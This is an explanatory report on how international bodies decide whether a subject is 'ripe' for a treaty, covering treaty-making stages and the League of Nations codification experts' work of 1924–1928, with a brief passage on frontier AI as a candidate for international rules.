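# How international bodies choose subjects for treaties, and why few reach agreement

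## What it means to call a subject ripe for a treaty

A treaty is a written agreement between two or more states that binds them under international law. In this report, a convention, such as the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, is a treaty that is open to many states and sets general rules. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary, or official custodian, of over 550 multilateral treaties (treaties among several states), according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012).

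Before states negotiate a convention, committees of lawyers, secretariats of international organisations or assemblies of governments choose its subject. Many of the subjects they consider go no further. A subject that deserves a conference is usually called "ripe". Delegates to the Hague Peace Conference of 1907 found themselves badly prepared. As the International Law Commission's *About the Commission* recounts, they proposed that a committee start work about two years before the next conference and find out which subjects were "ripe for embodiment in an international regulation". The First World War broke out before that conference could meet, but the League of Nations took up the word in the 1920s in its instructions to a committee of experts.

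People have used "ripe" to describe at least three different properties of a subject. The differences are easier to see once the reader knows what a proposal must go through to become a binding rule.

### From proposal to binding rule

As a hypothetical example, suppose universities and weather services launch uncrewed research balloons that drift across borders, and some come down in foreign fields. A government proposes a convention on who must return the instruments, who pays for damage, and whether the launcher must warn the countries downwind.

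Almost anyone can make such a proposal. In the United Nations' *Analytical Review of the Process* (1985), which reprints most of a 1980 study, the Secretary-General listed governments, expert groups, secretariats and non-governmental organisations among the sources of past proposals. He saw no sign that the source affected what later happened to them. The balloon proposal can still fail immediately if the body that receives it leaves it off the agenda.

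Next, a secretariat or a small group of specialists studies what national laws already provide, how much damage balloons do, and whether a treaty would help. These experts can end work on the subject by reporting that a treaty would not help. The Secretary-General thought that proper studies made organisations less likely to start projects they later had to abandon, though this was an impression from experience and he had no count to support it.

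The organisation then consults governments, often with a questionnaire before drafting begins and a request for comments once a text exists. Governments can end work on a subject by objecting, or delay it by not answering. When the General Assembly invited governments to comment on treaty-making itself, only three sets of observations arrived by the deadline, which was a late one, and the Secretary-General proposed postponing the item for a year.

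If a proposal survives that stage, somebody must decide to convene a conference. For a UN treaty, this is commonly the General Assembly, which decides case by case. Governments there can decline, wait, or settle for something less than a treaty, such as a declaration or a model law. The United Nations' *Review of the Multilateral Treaty-Making Process* (1982), the report of a working group of government delegates, records disagreement about what counts as the decision. Some wanted a formal, deliberate decision after the studies, while others thought that approving the funding was enough. Even a finished draft does not guarantee a conference. According to *Statute of the International Law Commission*, a note Sir Michael Wood wrote in 2008 as a member of the International Law Commission (ILC), the UN's expert body for putting international law into writing and developing it, the ILC can recommend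 that the Assembly take no action, take note of or adopt the report, recommend the draft to states with a view to a convention, or call a conference.

A diplomatic conference is a meeting of government delegates with authority to adopt a treaty text. Under Article 9 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs how states make treaties, two-thirds of the states present and voting must approve the text, unless the same majority chooses another rule. If 120 states vote, 80 must be in favour, so 41 can defeat the text. Under a consensus rule, a single participating state can defeat it by formally objecting. The Secretary-General observed that negotiations in the UN's outer space committee, which works by consensus, had no predictable end, but that governments seemed to accept the resulting treaties faster.

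States then sign the treaty. Most conventions make signature subject to ratification, so a signatory does not yet have any positive duties under the treaty. It must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and that duty ends once it makes clear that it will not join. A government that refuses to sign does not stop other states from signing.

Ratification is the act by which a state accepts a treaty as binding after delegates have adopted the text. A parliament may first have to approve the balloon convention and pass laws to carry it out. According to the United Nations handbook, the government must also deposit a formal instrument with the depositary before the state is bound internationally. There is generally no time limit, so a country can stay out of the convention either because its parliament votes it down or because a minister never acts on it.

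The last stage is entry into force, when the treaty begins to bind the states that have ratified it. Most conventions require a fixed number of ratifications. Some also require ratification by particular kinds of state, which can let a few governments delay the treaty for everyone. If the balloon convention needs thirty ratifications and gets twenty-six, it binds nobody, even though delegates have adopted it and ministers have signed it. The Vienna Convention itself was adopted in May 1969 but did not enter into force until January 1980. Even in force, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so a country that launches half the world's balloons can stay out, and the treaty will not restrict its launches.

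Only one generalisation about UN treaty-making seemed safe to the Secretary-General, which is that it almost always takes several stages, beginning in a small body and ending in one that represents the states concerned. In practice, negotiations sometimes start before anyone has formally decided to negotiate. But the power to stop a subject tends to pass from a few experts to many governments and then to their parliaments. Experts who call a subject ripe are therefore forecasting what governments and parliaments will do, possibly years later.

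### Writing down a rule and making a new one

Customary international law consists of unwritten rules that bind states without a treaty, because states follow them and accept them as law. The rules on treaties began as custom. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a glossary from 1999, states had long followed common practices in making agreements and accepted those practices as binding, and they negotiated the Vienna Convention to put them in writing.

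In the balloon example, suppose that for fifty years nearly every government has returned fallen instruments and said the law requires it. Lawyers drafting an article on return have to find out what states do and put it into words. A critic can show that they got it wrong by producing cases in which states kept what fell. Suppose also that a few countries send advance warnings, most do not, and none regards it as a duty. There is then no existing rule on warning to find, so the drafters have to choose how many hours' notice to require, who receives it and who pays for the system. Each choice puts a new burden on somebody. A government that accepts the article on warning therefore takes on a new obligation, whereas accepting the article on return confirms one it already had.

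Article 15 of the International Law Commission's Statute distinguishes codification from progressive development. Codification is "the more precise formulation and systematization of rules" in fields that already have extensive state practice, precedent and doctrine. Progressive development is the preparation of draft conventions on subjects that international law does not yet regulate, or on which state practice has not yet developed the law far enough.

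Codifying existing law and creating new law call for different authority. Liang (1950), *The Preparatory Work for the International Law Commission*, is an address he gave as head of the UN Secretariat's codification division shortly before the ILC first met. He argued that projects to create new law fell largely in economic and social fields that no international law yet covered, so political organs had to decide on them first, whereas for codification the ILC already had the whole body of existing law to work on. This seems right, if incomplete. A panel of jurists can report that a rule exists, but it has no authority to decide that weather services should spend money on warnings.

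Subjects rarely divide neatly into settled and unsettled law, and one can look settled until someone tries to write out all its rules. Liang's example was the law on consuls, the officials who look after a country's citizens and trade abroad. Lawyers generally regarded it as uncontroversial and easy to restate. But when the Harvard Research in International Law, a private American project, drafted a convention on consuls, its drafters found that universal international law fixed comparatively few of a consul's functions and privileges. They concluded that a code would be "to a large extent legislation".

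The ILC ran into the same difficulty, and in 1996 it called the distinction in its Statute "unworkable". Wood reports that in practice the Commission has used essentially one flexible procedure for all its main topics. The distinction has therefore failed as a way of sorting whole subjects, but it still works rather well for single articles, where one can ask whether a government would be confirming a duty it already has or taking on a new one.

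A well-settled custom may not need a treaty at all. The traditional argument for a treaty is that writing a custom down removes uncertainty, fills gaps and makes vague principles precise. But treaties are slow to make, and governments that negotiate the wording of a custom may discover that they never agreed on it. Governments can also rely on a written text that is not a treaty. Bordin (2014) observes that courts, governments and international organisations increasingly cite texts of the ILC as reflections of customary law, although no state has ratified them. He attributes this authority partly to who produced the texts and to their form, since they read like legislation and do not mark which provisions restate old law and which propose new law. If he is right, a subject can be suitable for a written text without being a good candidate for a treaty conference.

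### Three meanings of "ripe"

In one sense, a subject is ripe when the law on it is mature enough to write down, meaning that states have a consistent practice, courts have ruled on it, and scholars broadly agree on what the rule is. Lawyers are best placed to judge this kind of ripeness because most of the evidence is in documents.

Calling a subject ripe can also mean that governments are willing to bind themselves. The League's experts had to look for subjects whose regulation was both desirable and "realizable", and Liang explained that "realizable" referred to the chance of securing agreement at an international conference. Judging that chance requires a political prediction, and the best evidence for it comes from governments, which may be undecided, may sound reluctant as a bargaining tactic, and may lose office before ratification.

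"Ripe" can also mean that the problem cannot wait. Judging this requires evidence of how bad the harm is, how fast it is growing, and whether it will be harder to undo later. Engineers or doctors may know more about this than lawyers or diplomats.

These meanings are easily confused. In the United Nations working group of 1982, some delegates started from urgency, stressing that treaty proposals often came from a universally felt need. Others started from willingness and wanted sponsors to take account of certain prerequisites, among them widespread support from the main regions and from states with different political and legal systems. A third group warned that requiring sponsors to sound out other states first might damage the right of any state to propose a treaty. That is a fair point, because support sometimes appears only after a proposal has been made.

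A subject can pass one test and fail the others. The custom of returning fallen balloons is mature, but perhaps no government would hold a conference on it, because everyone already complies. If a balloon nearly brought down an airliner, warnings would become urgent, but there would still be little law on them, and the countries that launch most balloons would still not want to pay.

A treaty on a mature subject can still go years without entering into force. In 1986 states adopted a second Vienna convention, which extended the written law of treaties to agreements with international organisations. Much of the law was mature, since the 1969 convention had already set out the basic rules. Yet the 1986 convention had still not entered into force in 1999, when the United Nations compiled its glossary. Governments may have neglected to ratify it rather than opposed it, because they lose little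 by not ratifying when the customary rules already work.

States made treaties on outer space without first building up the long practice that codification presupposes. Their willingness to make rules for a young field was enough. The first satellite reached orbit in 1957, and by 1980 the UN had produced five treaties on activities in space, all through a committee that decided by consensus.

The international criminal court is an example of a subject that was urgent but lacked the other conditions for a treaty. In 1948, soon after the Nuremberg trials, many UN delegates favoured an international court that could try people for genocide, and the General Assembly asked the International Law Commission to study whether one was desirable and possible. The Commission completed its draft statute in 1994, and states adopted the court's founding treaty in 1998. It would be rash to blame the delay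 on any one of the many things that happened in those fifty years, but a widely felt need was plainly not enough to bring about a treaty.

When a problem is pressing and a treaty is far off, governments often choose a quicker instrument. According to the United Nations review, the General Assembly frequently adopts a declaration first, to improve matters while work on a treaty continues or to try out principles before fixing them in a treaty. It adopted a Declaration on the Rights of the Child in 1959 and a convention on the same subject in 1989. So calling a subject "not ripe for a treaty" need not mean that states should do nothing. The reason it is not ripe also matters, because more research may help when the law is unclear but will do little when a government understands the proposal and dislikes it.

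Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, is a recent candidate for international rules. Some governments and researchers want such rules because a system built in one country could cause serious harm in others, such as by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. They also argue that a government that restrains its own developers can't be sure its rivals will do the same. The possibility of harm is a reason to consider the subject urgent. The concern about rivals is relevant to whether governments are willing to agree, since it implies that some would accept limits only if others did too.

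## How the League's experts drew up their list, 1924–1928

The League of Nations rejected this kind of selection when jurists first proposed it. In 1920 the committee that drafted the plan for the League's world court, the Permanent Court of International Justice, recommended a series of conferences to restate the established rules of international law, amend them in light of the war, settle disputed points, and address matters that the law did not yet regulate adequately. As Finch recounts in *The Progressive Codification of International Law* (1925), the League's Council endorsed a modified version. The Assembly of member states then rejected it after Lord Robert Cecil objected that international relations had not reached a stage at which codification was desirable.

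The Assembly reversed itself in 1924, on a proposal from Sweden, whose delegation wanted to ask member states which subjects deserved examination. According to *Ten Years of World Co-operation* (1930), the League Secretariat's own history, the Assembly thought the question might embarrass many governments and preferred to leave the selection to a special committee. The worry is understandable, since a government that names a subject shows its neighbours which rules it wants changed. But the decision meant that a group of jurists had to guess what governments would accept before any government had stated its views.

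### The resolution of 1924

On 22 September 1924 the Assembly asked the Council to appoint a Committee of Experts for the Progressive Codification of International Law. The United Nations' *Progressive Development of International Law and Its Codification* (1946), a memorandum by the UN Secretariat, reprints the resolution in full. The committee had three tasks, in a fixed order:

1. Prepare a provisional list of the subjects whose regulation by international agreement seemed most "desirable and realizable" at the time.
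2. Examine the replies of governments, inside and outside the League, after the Secretariat had sent them the list.
3. Report to the Council on the questions that were "sufficiently ripe", and on the procedure for preparing conferences to settle them.

The resolution does not define these terms, but the order of the tasks suggests that "ripe" was the stricter test. The experts could use their own knowledge to judge whether a subject was desirable and realizable. They had to read governments' views on it before they could call it ripe.

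The closest thing to a definition is advice that the League of Nations history quotes just before its account of the resolution. The advice was to go step by step and call a conference on a question only if it was urgent enough to demand immediate consideration, and if legal knowledge or treaties between particular states had developed far enough to make an international solution practicable. These conditions cover urgency and the maturity of the law, while the willingness of governments was considered mainly through the word "realizable".

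The Assembly also told the committee to consult the most authoritative learned societies in international law and not to trespass on any official initiative that a state had already taken. In 1927, the second instruction kept two subjects from going to governments.

### Seventeen seats and eleven sub-committees

The Council chose the committee's members at its Rome session in December 1924. The Assembly had asked for people who were individually qualified and together represented "the main forms of civilization and the principal legal systems of the world". According to the International Law Commission's *League of Nations Codification Conference*, the committee consisted of seventeen experts. Finch lists fifteen named members, a Spanish legal adviser (Cristóbal Botella later filled this place) and an expert in Muslim law. The United Nations memorandum, however, lists only sixteen people,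 omitting the expert in Muslim law. Time magazine also counted sixteen jurists at the first session. Seventeen is therefore the safest figure for the number of seats.

Eleven of the sixteen experts came from Europe, and the others came from Argentina, China, El Salvador, Japan and the United States. Hjalmar Hammarskjöld, a provincial governor and former prime minister of Sweden, chaired the group. Several were professors, including James Brierly of Oxford, Walther Schücking of Berlin and Charles de Visscher of Ghent. Bernard Loder was president of the Permanent Court of International Justice, and Wang Chung-hui was one of its deputy judges. George Wickersham had been Attorney General of the United States, which had refused to join the League.

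Some of the members served or advised their governments. Henri Fromageot was a legal adviser to the French foreign ministry and de Visscher to the Belgian one, while Gustavo Guerrero of El Salvador and Adalbert Mastny of Czechoslovakia were their countries' ministers in Paris and London. These ties probably helped the committee judge what was realizable, because the men knew what their own ministries would resist. They gave the committee no such knowledge of the many countries without a member.

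The committee first met in Geneva from 1 to 8 April 1925. It divided its provisional subjects among eleven sub-committees of one to three members and asked for results by 15 October. Each sub-committee had a rapporteur, the member who drafts the report. De Visscher sat on four of the sub-committees, while Hammarskjöld, Fromageot and Loder sat on none.

The League of Nations history refers to eleven questions on this first list but names only ten. Finch's list of sub-committees includes the missing one, limitation, presumably the rule that a claim lapses if nobody presses it for long enough. Another sub-committee had to list subjects in private international law, the rules that determine which country's law governs a dispute between private parties. The table shows what had happened to each subject by the end of January 1926, based on the contents of *Documents from the League of Nations Committee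 of Experts* (1926), the American Society of International Law's reprint of the committee's papers.

| Subject | Rapporteur | Outcome by January 1926 |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Rundstein (Poland) | Questionnaire 1 |
| Territorial waters | Schücking (Germany) | Questionnaire 2 |
| Diplomatic privileges and immunities | Diena (Italy) | Questionnaire 3 |
| Responsibility of states for damage to foreigners | Guerrero (El Salvador) | Questionnaire 4 |
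| Procedure of conferences and of treaty-making | Mastny (Czechoslovakia) | Questionnaire 5 |
| Piracy | Matsuda (Japan) | Questionnaire 6 |
| Exploitation of the products of the sea | Suárez (Argentina) | Questionnaire 7 |
| Extradition | Brierly (Britain) | Report, no questionnaire |
| Crimes committed abroad | Brierly (Britain) | Report, no questionnaire |
| Government ships used for trade | Barbosa de Magalhães (Portugal) | Report, no questionnaire |
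| Limitation | de Visscher (Belgium) | Neither report nor questionnaire |

The committee had already made its largest exclusion at its first session, before anyone had studied any subject, by postponing all questions of war and neutrality, as well as private international law. The jurists of 1920 had wanted to start with the fields of law that the war had affected.

### What went out to governments in January 1926

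The learned societies had a chance to influence the list before governments saw it. The committee asked eight of them which problems would be most desirable to solve by international agreement, and which would be easiest. It wanted topics, not draft treaties. The American Society of International Law responded enthusiastically. It appointed a special committee of seven and, according to Finch, planned to have its views in Geneva by 15 October 1925. But the special committee's report is dated 24 April 1926 in the Society's own reprint, almost three months after the experts had settled their first seven questionnaires. Unless the Society had sent something earlier, its advice came too late to affect those questionnaires. The experts did have replies from other societies when they met again.

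That second session ran from 12 to 29 January 1926. A "questionnaire" was a sub-committee's report on one subject, sometimes with draft articles, which the League sent to governments for their views. The research behind these reports varied greatly. In the American reprint, the report on territorial waters takes up 86 pages and the one on piracy eight. Rudnicki (2012), in *Attempts to Codify the International Law of Piracy*, points out that the piracy report cited no scholarly texts, cases or state practice. Wang, the only other member of that sub-committee, could not attend, so Matsuda amended the text without his agreement. Governments could not easily tell which articles in the piracy report restated existing law and which proposed something new.

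In deciding what to send, the committee took special pains to keep to problems it thought it could solve without meeting political obstacles, according to a passage Rudnicki quotes from Shabtai Rosenne's 1972 edition of its papers. In other words, the experts gave heavy weight to whether a subject was "realizable".

The committee could also remove political questions from within a subject, which helps reconcile this policy with a list that seems to contradict it. Nationality determines whom a state may conscript and whom it must let in, and the League's history, four years later, called it "an essentially political problem". The width of territorial waters affected fishing and naval warfare, and governments failed to agree on it in 1930. The League's history describes the first topic on the list as conflicts of laws on nationality, which is narrower than nationality as a whole. It covers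 cases where two countries claim the same person or neither does, and it leaves each country to decide whom it will accept.

The American lawyer Arthur Kuhn noticed the same habit. In Kuhn (1928), *Coordination between the League and the Pan American Union*, he compared the Geneva committee with the jurists who were drafting codes for the American republics. He found that the Geneva reports tended towards legislation on narrow topics, and only where worldwide agreement seemed possible, while the American jurists tended to declare principles for an entire subject. The American republics also took up topics that Geneva had put aside, including neutrality. At Havana in 1928 they adopted eleven conventions, one of them on maritime neutrality, though with reservations and abstentions. A regional group has fewer governments to satisfy, but Kuhn warned that its treaties could conflict with others.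 Argentina's delegate at Havana pointed out that there were now three aviation conventions with conflicting rules, and that some Latin American states had signed all three.

### Extradition without a list of crimes

The effect of this caution is clearest in extradition, the surrender of a person by one state to another that wants to try or punish him. Extradition was a strong candidate because fugitives were using cars and aircraft, the war had increased the number of borders to cross, and nearly every state already surrendered suspects under treaties. Kuhn (1926), *Report on Extradition by the Committee of Experts*, judged it well advanced for codification in both doctrine and practice. The practice consisted mostly of treaties between pairs of countries, with little general custom behind it. Central American states had signed a joint treaty in 1923, but a treaty that the United States and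 eleven other countries of the Western Hemisphere signed in 1902 was never ratified.

Brierly wrote the report, and de Visscher added observations. On the strength of their work, the committee concluded that a general convention could deal with five questions:

- whether a third state must let a prisoner pass through its territory on the way to the state that requested him;
- which state has priority when two of them want the same person;
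- how far the receiving state may try him for a different offence, or pass him on to another country;
- whether a state may delay surrender because he faces charges or a sentence there for another crime;
- who pays, where the committee simply proposed to confirm the usual rule that the requesting state does.

A convention on these points would have settled who paid to transport a prisoner, but not which prisoners governments had to hand over. The obvious way to settle that was a list of extraditable crimes, but Brierly left it out for two reasons. He argued that neighbouring states need a longer list than states with no common border, and that a uniform list was hardly possible without uniform criminal law, which did not exist.

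Kuhn answered both points. A convention could adopt a minimum list that most states would accept, and neighbours could add to it by separate agreement. If differences in criminal law were an obstacle, they should also have prevented treaties between pairs of countries, but countries with very different legal systems had made many such treaties. He thought countries' ideas of the more serious crimes were similar enough. The lists in United States treaties had not varied greatly over the years, and the later ones mostly just added crimes.

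Kuhn's answer to the first reason seems right, and Brierly would probably have struggled to object to a minimum list. His second answer is weaker. A treaty between two countries requires only two criminal codes to correspond, whereas a general convention requires dozens. Similar lists across one country's treaties also do not prove that the world agrees, since American negotiators may simply have kept bringing the same draft.

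Brierly and de Visscher preferred another method, under which states would surrender anyone accused of an act that carried a certain minimum penalty. The Central American treaty worked this way. Suppose the minimum is two years in prison, and one country punishes forgery with five years while its neighbour punishes it with one. Forgery then meets the minimum under only one country's law, so the convention has to say whose penalty decides. Kuhn objected that penalties varied between countries much more than definitions of crimes did. They also depended on each country's ideas of social progress, and courts were increasingly adjusting them to the offender's circumstances. If Kuhn was right, Brierly had rejected one test because national laws differed and then chosen another on which they differed more.

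The committee also left out the definition of political crimes because it thought agreement would be too difficult, and its pessimism looks well founded. Nearly all extradition treaties excluded such crimes, but no definition was generally accepted by states. In 1880 the Institute of International Law, a body of leading scholars, had agreed that the state receiving an extradition request has the sovereign right to decide whether an act is political. De Visscher observed that this means judging a foreigner's motives, which had often caused trouble between states. Switzerland, which had long sheltered political refugees, was one example.

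There was also disagreement over whether a state should surrender its own citizens. Most countries refused to, but Britain and the United States had no objection in principle because they based criminal jurisdiction on where the crime took place. Brierly was unconvinced by the usual defence of refusal, that a country can try its own citizens at home for crimes committed elsewhere. He argued that the evidence is abroad, and that a citizen who escapes home after a foreign court has convicted him may go free because he cannot be tried twice. He added that a government that distrusts foreign courts should refuse to surrender anyone to them. Yet he recommended only an optional clause for willing states. De Visscher wanted to go further and ask whether a convention could oblige every state that refused to surrender its citizens to prosecute them.

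The suggested duty to surrender or prosecute suspects might have produced a useful treaty, because a state could accept it and still refuse to extradite its own citizens. Belgium already had a law of this kind from 1878. The committee sent governments no questionnaire on extradition, so it never found out whether they would have accepted such a duty.

### Other subjects that the experts dropped

Brierly and de Visscher also reported on criminal jurisdiction over acts committed abroad. The committee found that a general convention, "although desirable would encounter grave political and other obstacles". A second comment, in the same issue as Kuhn's article on extradition, analyses the reasons for this, which differed for each part of the subject.

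The subject of crimes committed outside a state's territory failed for three reasons, each applying to a different kind of case. The sub-committee thought a state's right to try its own citizens for crimes committed abroad was so well established that a convention would serve no purpose. The law on crimes committed by foreigners outside the territory of any state, such as on the high seas, was too confused to write down, because the sub-committee found no single principle behind the cases in which states claimed jurisdiction. The sub-committee gave most of its attention to the prosecution of foreigners for something they did inside another country. The political obstacles were presumably gravest here, because such a prosecution intrudes on the other country's authority over its own territory.

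It is harder to explain why the committee sent no questionnaire on government merchant ships after publishing a report on them in January 1926. States were running such ships, and courts had to decide whether a ship carrying ordinary cargo had the immunity of a warship. The committee left even less record of its work on limitation.

In 1927 the committee held back two subjects because it had been instructed not to trespass on the initiatives of particular states. It told the Council that it would have sent questionnaires on them, but the Netherlands had already placed them on the agenda of a conference on private international law at The Hague. Kuhn found this in the Council's minutes but does not name the subjects. They may well have been when a state should recognise a foreign company as a legal person and how to decide a company's nationality. The committee published reports on both company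 questions that year without questionnaires, as it did with the most-favoured-nation clause, under which a state promises another the best trading terms it gives to anyone. Unlike extradition, the subjects dropped because another conference had them were still being worked on.

### Thirty replies and the number of ripe subjects

About thirty governments, including the United States, had replied by the committee's third session, held from 22 March to 2 April 1927. Rudnicki reports that most of the replies encouraged the committee in its view that agreement on the seven subjects was desirable and feasible.

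This support was weaker than it sounds. A footnote to the committee's *General Report on Procedure* (1928) describes five more replies, which arrived after the session and contained little. Egypt had no objection to considering any of the seven subjects, subject to observations on five. Haiti addressed only the responsibility of states. New Zealand wished to be associated with Britain's reply, Turkey wanted for the moment only to follow the work, and Guatemala promised to answer later. None of these governments was opposed, but their replies hardly showed that they were willing to sign anything. Including these five, only about thirty-five governments had responded in any form, whereas forty-seven attended the conference in 1930. So at least a dozen or so of the governments whose agreement the League would need had given the experts no view.

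A government could also favour a subject but dislike the rules proposed for it. Rudnicki found that the replies on piracy raised serious questions about every draft article. The committee asked whether a subject was suitable for agreement, and a government could say yes in the hope of an agreement on its own terms.

After reading the replies, the committee reported which questions were ripe. Accounts of its decision disagree. According to the International Law Commission, the experts considered five topics ripe. The League of Nations history also lists five: nationality, territorial waters, the responsibility of states, piracy, and diplomatic privileges. This list omits the procedure of conferences and the products of the sea, although governments had received questionnaires on both.

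The committee's own papers suggest that it found seven questions ripe. The contents of *Documents from the League of Nations Committee of Experts* (1928) show that the report on ripe questions had a single annex, which analysed the replies to questionnaires 1 to 7. The committee also issued a general report on procedure and two special ones, on how to proceed with the rules for conferences and with the products of the sea. A footnote in the ripe-questions report, the *Report to the Council of the League of Nations* (1928), refers readers to all three. The 1924 resolution required the committee to recommend a procedure for questions that it found ripe, and it had no reason to do so for two subjects that it had just rejected.

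Most likely, the committee called all seven subjects ripe but thought only five belonged at a general codification conference, and later writers merged the two judgements. This is an inference from how the committee arranged its documents, but the two special reports are hard to explain otherwise. If so, calling a subject "ripe" did not imply a particular kind of meeting. Fisheries, for example, might need a conference of marine experts more than one of lawyers.

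If the figure of seven is right, the experts kept every subject on which they consulted governments. They had already dropped extradition, crimes abroad, government ships and limitation before governments could comment. Either they had predicted the replies well, or they had treated the absence of strong objections as agreement. What governments did with the list a few months later suggests that the second explanation accounts for much of the result.

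### The second round

At the same session the committee issued four more questionnaires. They covered the delivery of court documents and requests for evidence between countries in criminal cases, the legal position and functions of consuls, a revision of the ranks of diplomats, and the power of courts to hear cases against foreign states. Rudnicki describes these subjects as already ripe in 1927. That seems premature, because the committee had only just sent out the questionnaires, and under the resolution it could not call a subject ripe until it had examined the replies.

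The four subjects were mostly narrow and technical, as was usual for the committee, though lawsuits against foreign states could touch on politics. The paper on consuls took up only seven pages in the American reprint, which is short for a subject on which the Harvard drafters found so little settled law.

Hammarskjöld sounded doubtful about the future of the work. He wrote to the Secretary-General on 2 April 1927, in a letter Kuhn quotes, that enthusiasm for codification seemed to be finding new channels elsewhere that might prove more fruitful. He left it to the League's regular organs to decide how to respond. That September the Assembly asked the committee to complete its work, and a second report on ripe questions followed in 1928.

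The second round appears to have been more selective. The United Nations memorandum lists diplomatic privileges, piracy, consuls, and the position of states before foreign courts as the subjects left for future conferences. The last two came from the new questionnaires, so court documents and diplomatic ranks had probably dropped out by then. The League never held a second codification conference that could have taken up the remaining four.

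## How governments cut the list to three subjects in 1927

The experts finished their first report on ripe subjects in April 1927, and the League's Council, a small body of member governments, took it up on 13 June. August Zaleski, the Polish foreign minister, presented a report on the experts' proposals. The Council then referred the matter to the Assembly, where a sub-committee of the First (legal) Committee examined it, with Nicolas Politis of Greece as rapporteur. On 27 September 1927, as Rudnicki recounts, the Assembly decided to hold a conference on nationality, territorial waters and the responsibility of states for damage to foreigners. It thought the conference might meet at The Hague in 1929.

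Zaleski and Politis worked from the experts' reports and the replies of governments. Zaleski was cautious about cutting the list, and said only that it was "perhaps doubtful" whether piracy deserved a place if the conference had to be made smaller. *Codification of International Law*, a chapter of the League Secretariat's history, attributes the rejection of piracy and diplomatic privileges jointly to the Council and the Assembly. It is probably fairest to say that the Council suggested the cut and the Assembly made it.

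The Assembly also gave the experts less influence over the next stage. The experts had proposed that the preparatory work should produce draft conventions. According to the International Law Commission, the Assembly instead wanted a new committee of five to report where governments agreed and disagreed, and to leave the drafting to the conference. Paraguay's delegate had asked for a comprehensive plan for codifying all of international law. The First Committee was sympathetic but preferred to wait, so the League went on choosing subjects one by one.

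### Piracy and diplomatic privileges

Piracy had looked like a safe choice. Edwin Dickinson, writing in the *American Journal of International Law* in 1926, thought it probably as ripe for codification "in the orthodox sense" as any subject in international law. He was less impressed by Matsuda's report and draft articles, and suggested that the committee might have done as well to send governments only the subject and a brief reason for listing it. Still, he expected piracy to go forward unless governments' replies were "positively discouraging", which he thought unlikely.

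Governments raised many questions about Matsuda's draft. It defined piracy as plunder or violence on the high sea for private ends, and excluded acts with a purely political object. Under the draft, any warship could capture a pirate ship, and could continue a chase into another country's territorial waters unless that country could take over. The capturing state would normally try the crew. Rubin's *The Law of Piracy* reports that only Portugal compared the definition with history. Portugal pointed out that Norman pirates, and later those of the Mediterranean, had raided coasts as well as operating on the high seas.

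Zaleski gave the Council several reasons for leaving piracy out. He doubted that it was of enough real interest at the time, and said it was neither urgent nor of vital interest to every state. He added that some governments' replies pointed to difficulties in reaching a universal agreement. Politis took the same view in September, writing that a universal agreement seemed "somewhat difficult at the present time" and that piracy was not important enough for the agenda.

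Most of this is compatible with Dickinson's judgement. He was asking whether the law on a subject was mature enough to write down. Zaleski was asking whether a conference should spend time on it, which could be doubtful even if the law was mature.

They did disagree about how hard it would be to reach agreement, and Dickinson seems to have been too optimistic. The Harvard Research in International Law published its own draft convention on piracy, with nineteen articles, in 1932. Rudnicki quotes its finding that opinion differed remarkably on what piracy is, in what sense it is a crime against international law, and whether every state may prosecute pirates. The law in 1927 was less settled than its long history suggested, but the disagreement was mostly among writers, and governments might have settled it by bargaining, as they did when they included piracy in a convention on the high seas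 in 1958.

The case against including diplomatic privileges, such as an ambassador's immunity from arrest, was weaker. Politis gave the same two reasons as for piracy, that universal agreement seemed somewhat difficult and that the subject was not important enough. Zaleski's point about narrow interest could hardly apply, since nearly every state sends and receives diplomats. According to the United Nations memorandum of 1946, the American republics adopted a convention on diplomatic officers at Havana in 1928, only months after the Assembly's decision. That regional agreement does not prove Politis wrong about a universal one.

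Governments could manage without a treaty, which is a more convincing reason for dropping the subject, though Politis is not known to have given it. A country that mistreats foreign diplomats puts its own at risk, so governments have a strong incentive to respect the customary rules, even if they disagree about some details.

### Importance, urgency and room on the agenda

The experts had looked for subjects whose regulation was desirable and realizable. Zaleski and Politis kept the second of these tests, with the advantage that governments had now replied. They also applied four tests that the Assembly had not spelled out in its 1924 resolution:

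- **Importance:** does the subject matter enough in the present state of the world?
- **Urgency:** would waiting do any harm?
- **Breadth of interest:** is it a vital concern for all states, or only for some?
- **Room on the agenda:** can the conference deal with it as well as the other subjects?

Urgency had featured in earlier advice to the League, but the experts' instructions had left it out.

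Unlike the other tests, room on the agenda depends on the conference as well as the subject. Piracy might have passed if the League had planned a longer meeting or a second one. A subject that fails for lack of room may still be ripe, and the experts later kept both piracy and diplomatic privileges on their list for future conferences. The concern about overloading the agenda was reasonable, since delegates at The Hague in 1930 had trouble considering even three subjects thoroughly in a month.

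Governments' support for a subject does not fully explain which subjects survived. The Spectator (1929) reported that twenty-one states had told the experts that codifying the law of territorial waters was both desirable and practicable, and that other topics had won far fewer votes. This helps explain why territorial waters stayed on the agenda. It would explain why nationality and the responsibility of states also stayed only if they had won clearly more votes than piracy and diplomatic privileges, and The Spectator's summary does not show whether they did.

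Difficulty explains the cuts even less well. The League's history calls nationality "one of the most delicate and difficult matters to regulate", because it affects every phase of a state's life. Territorial waters had wide support, but France and Italy, two important maritime states, did not share the majority's view. If the Assembly had removed subjects simply because universal agreement looked difficult, it should have doubted nationality and territorial waters at least as much, yet it kept both.

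A subject's importance probably mattered more. Governments tend to regard a rule as important when they have a lot to lose from the wrong one, which also makes them harder to satisfy. The experts had tried to avoid political obstacles, but governments removed piracy and diplomatic privileges because they considered them less important. That left the conference with subjects on which governments were likely to lose more by compromising.

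### Subjects for other bodies

The other two subjects in the experts' questionnaires were conference procedure and the products of the sea, and the Assembly gave these to other parts of the League.

Conference procedure went to the League's Secretariat for investigation. This was a sensible choice because the Secretariat had experience organising conferences, and the League could improve its own methods without asking parliaments to ratify anything. The Assembly later passed several resolutions on how League conferences should conclude conventions.

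The products of the sea were a more pressing matter. José León Suárez, the Argentine expert who had studied the subject alone, warned that useful marine species would become extinct without international regulation. *Exploitation of the Products of the Sea* (Anderson, 1926) summarised his argument for American lawyers. A few countries had made fisheries agreements, but these were local and dealt mainly with policing, reciprocity and trade, while Suárez wanted rules based on biology. He believed that sea creatures depended on one another even more closely than land animals did, so the loss of certain species could lead to the extinction of others.

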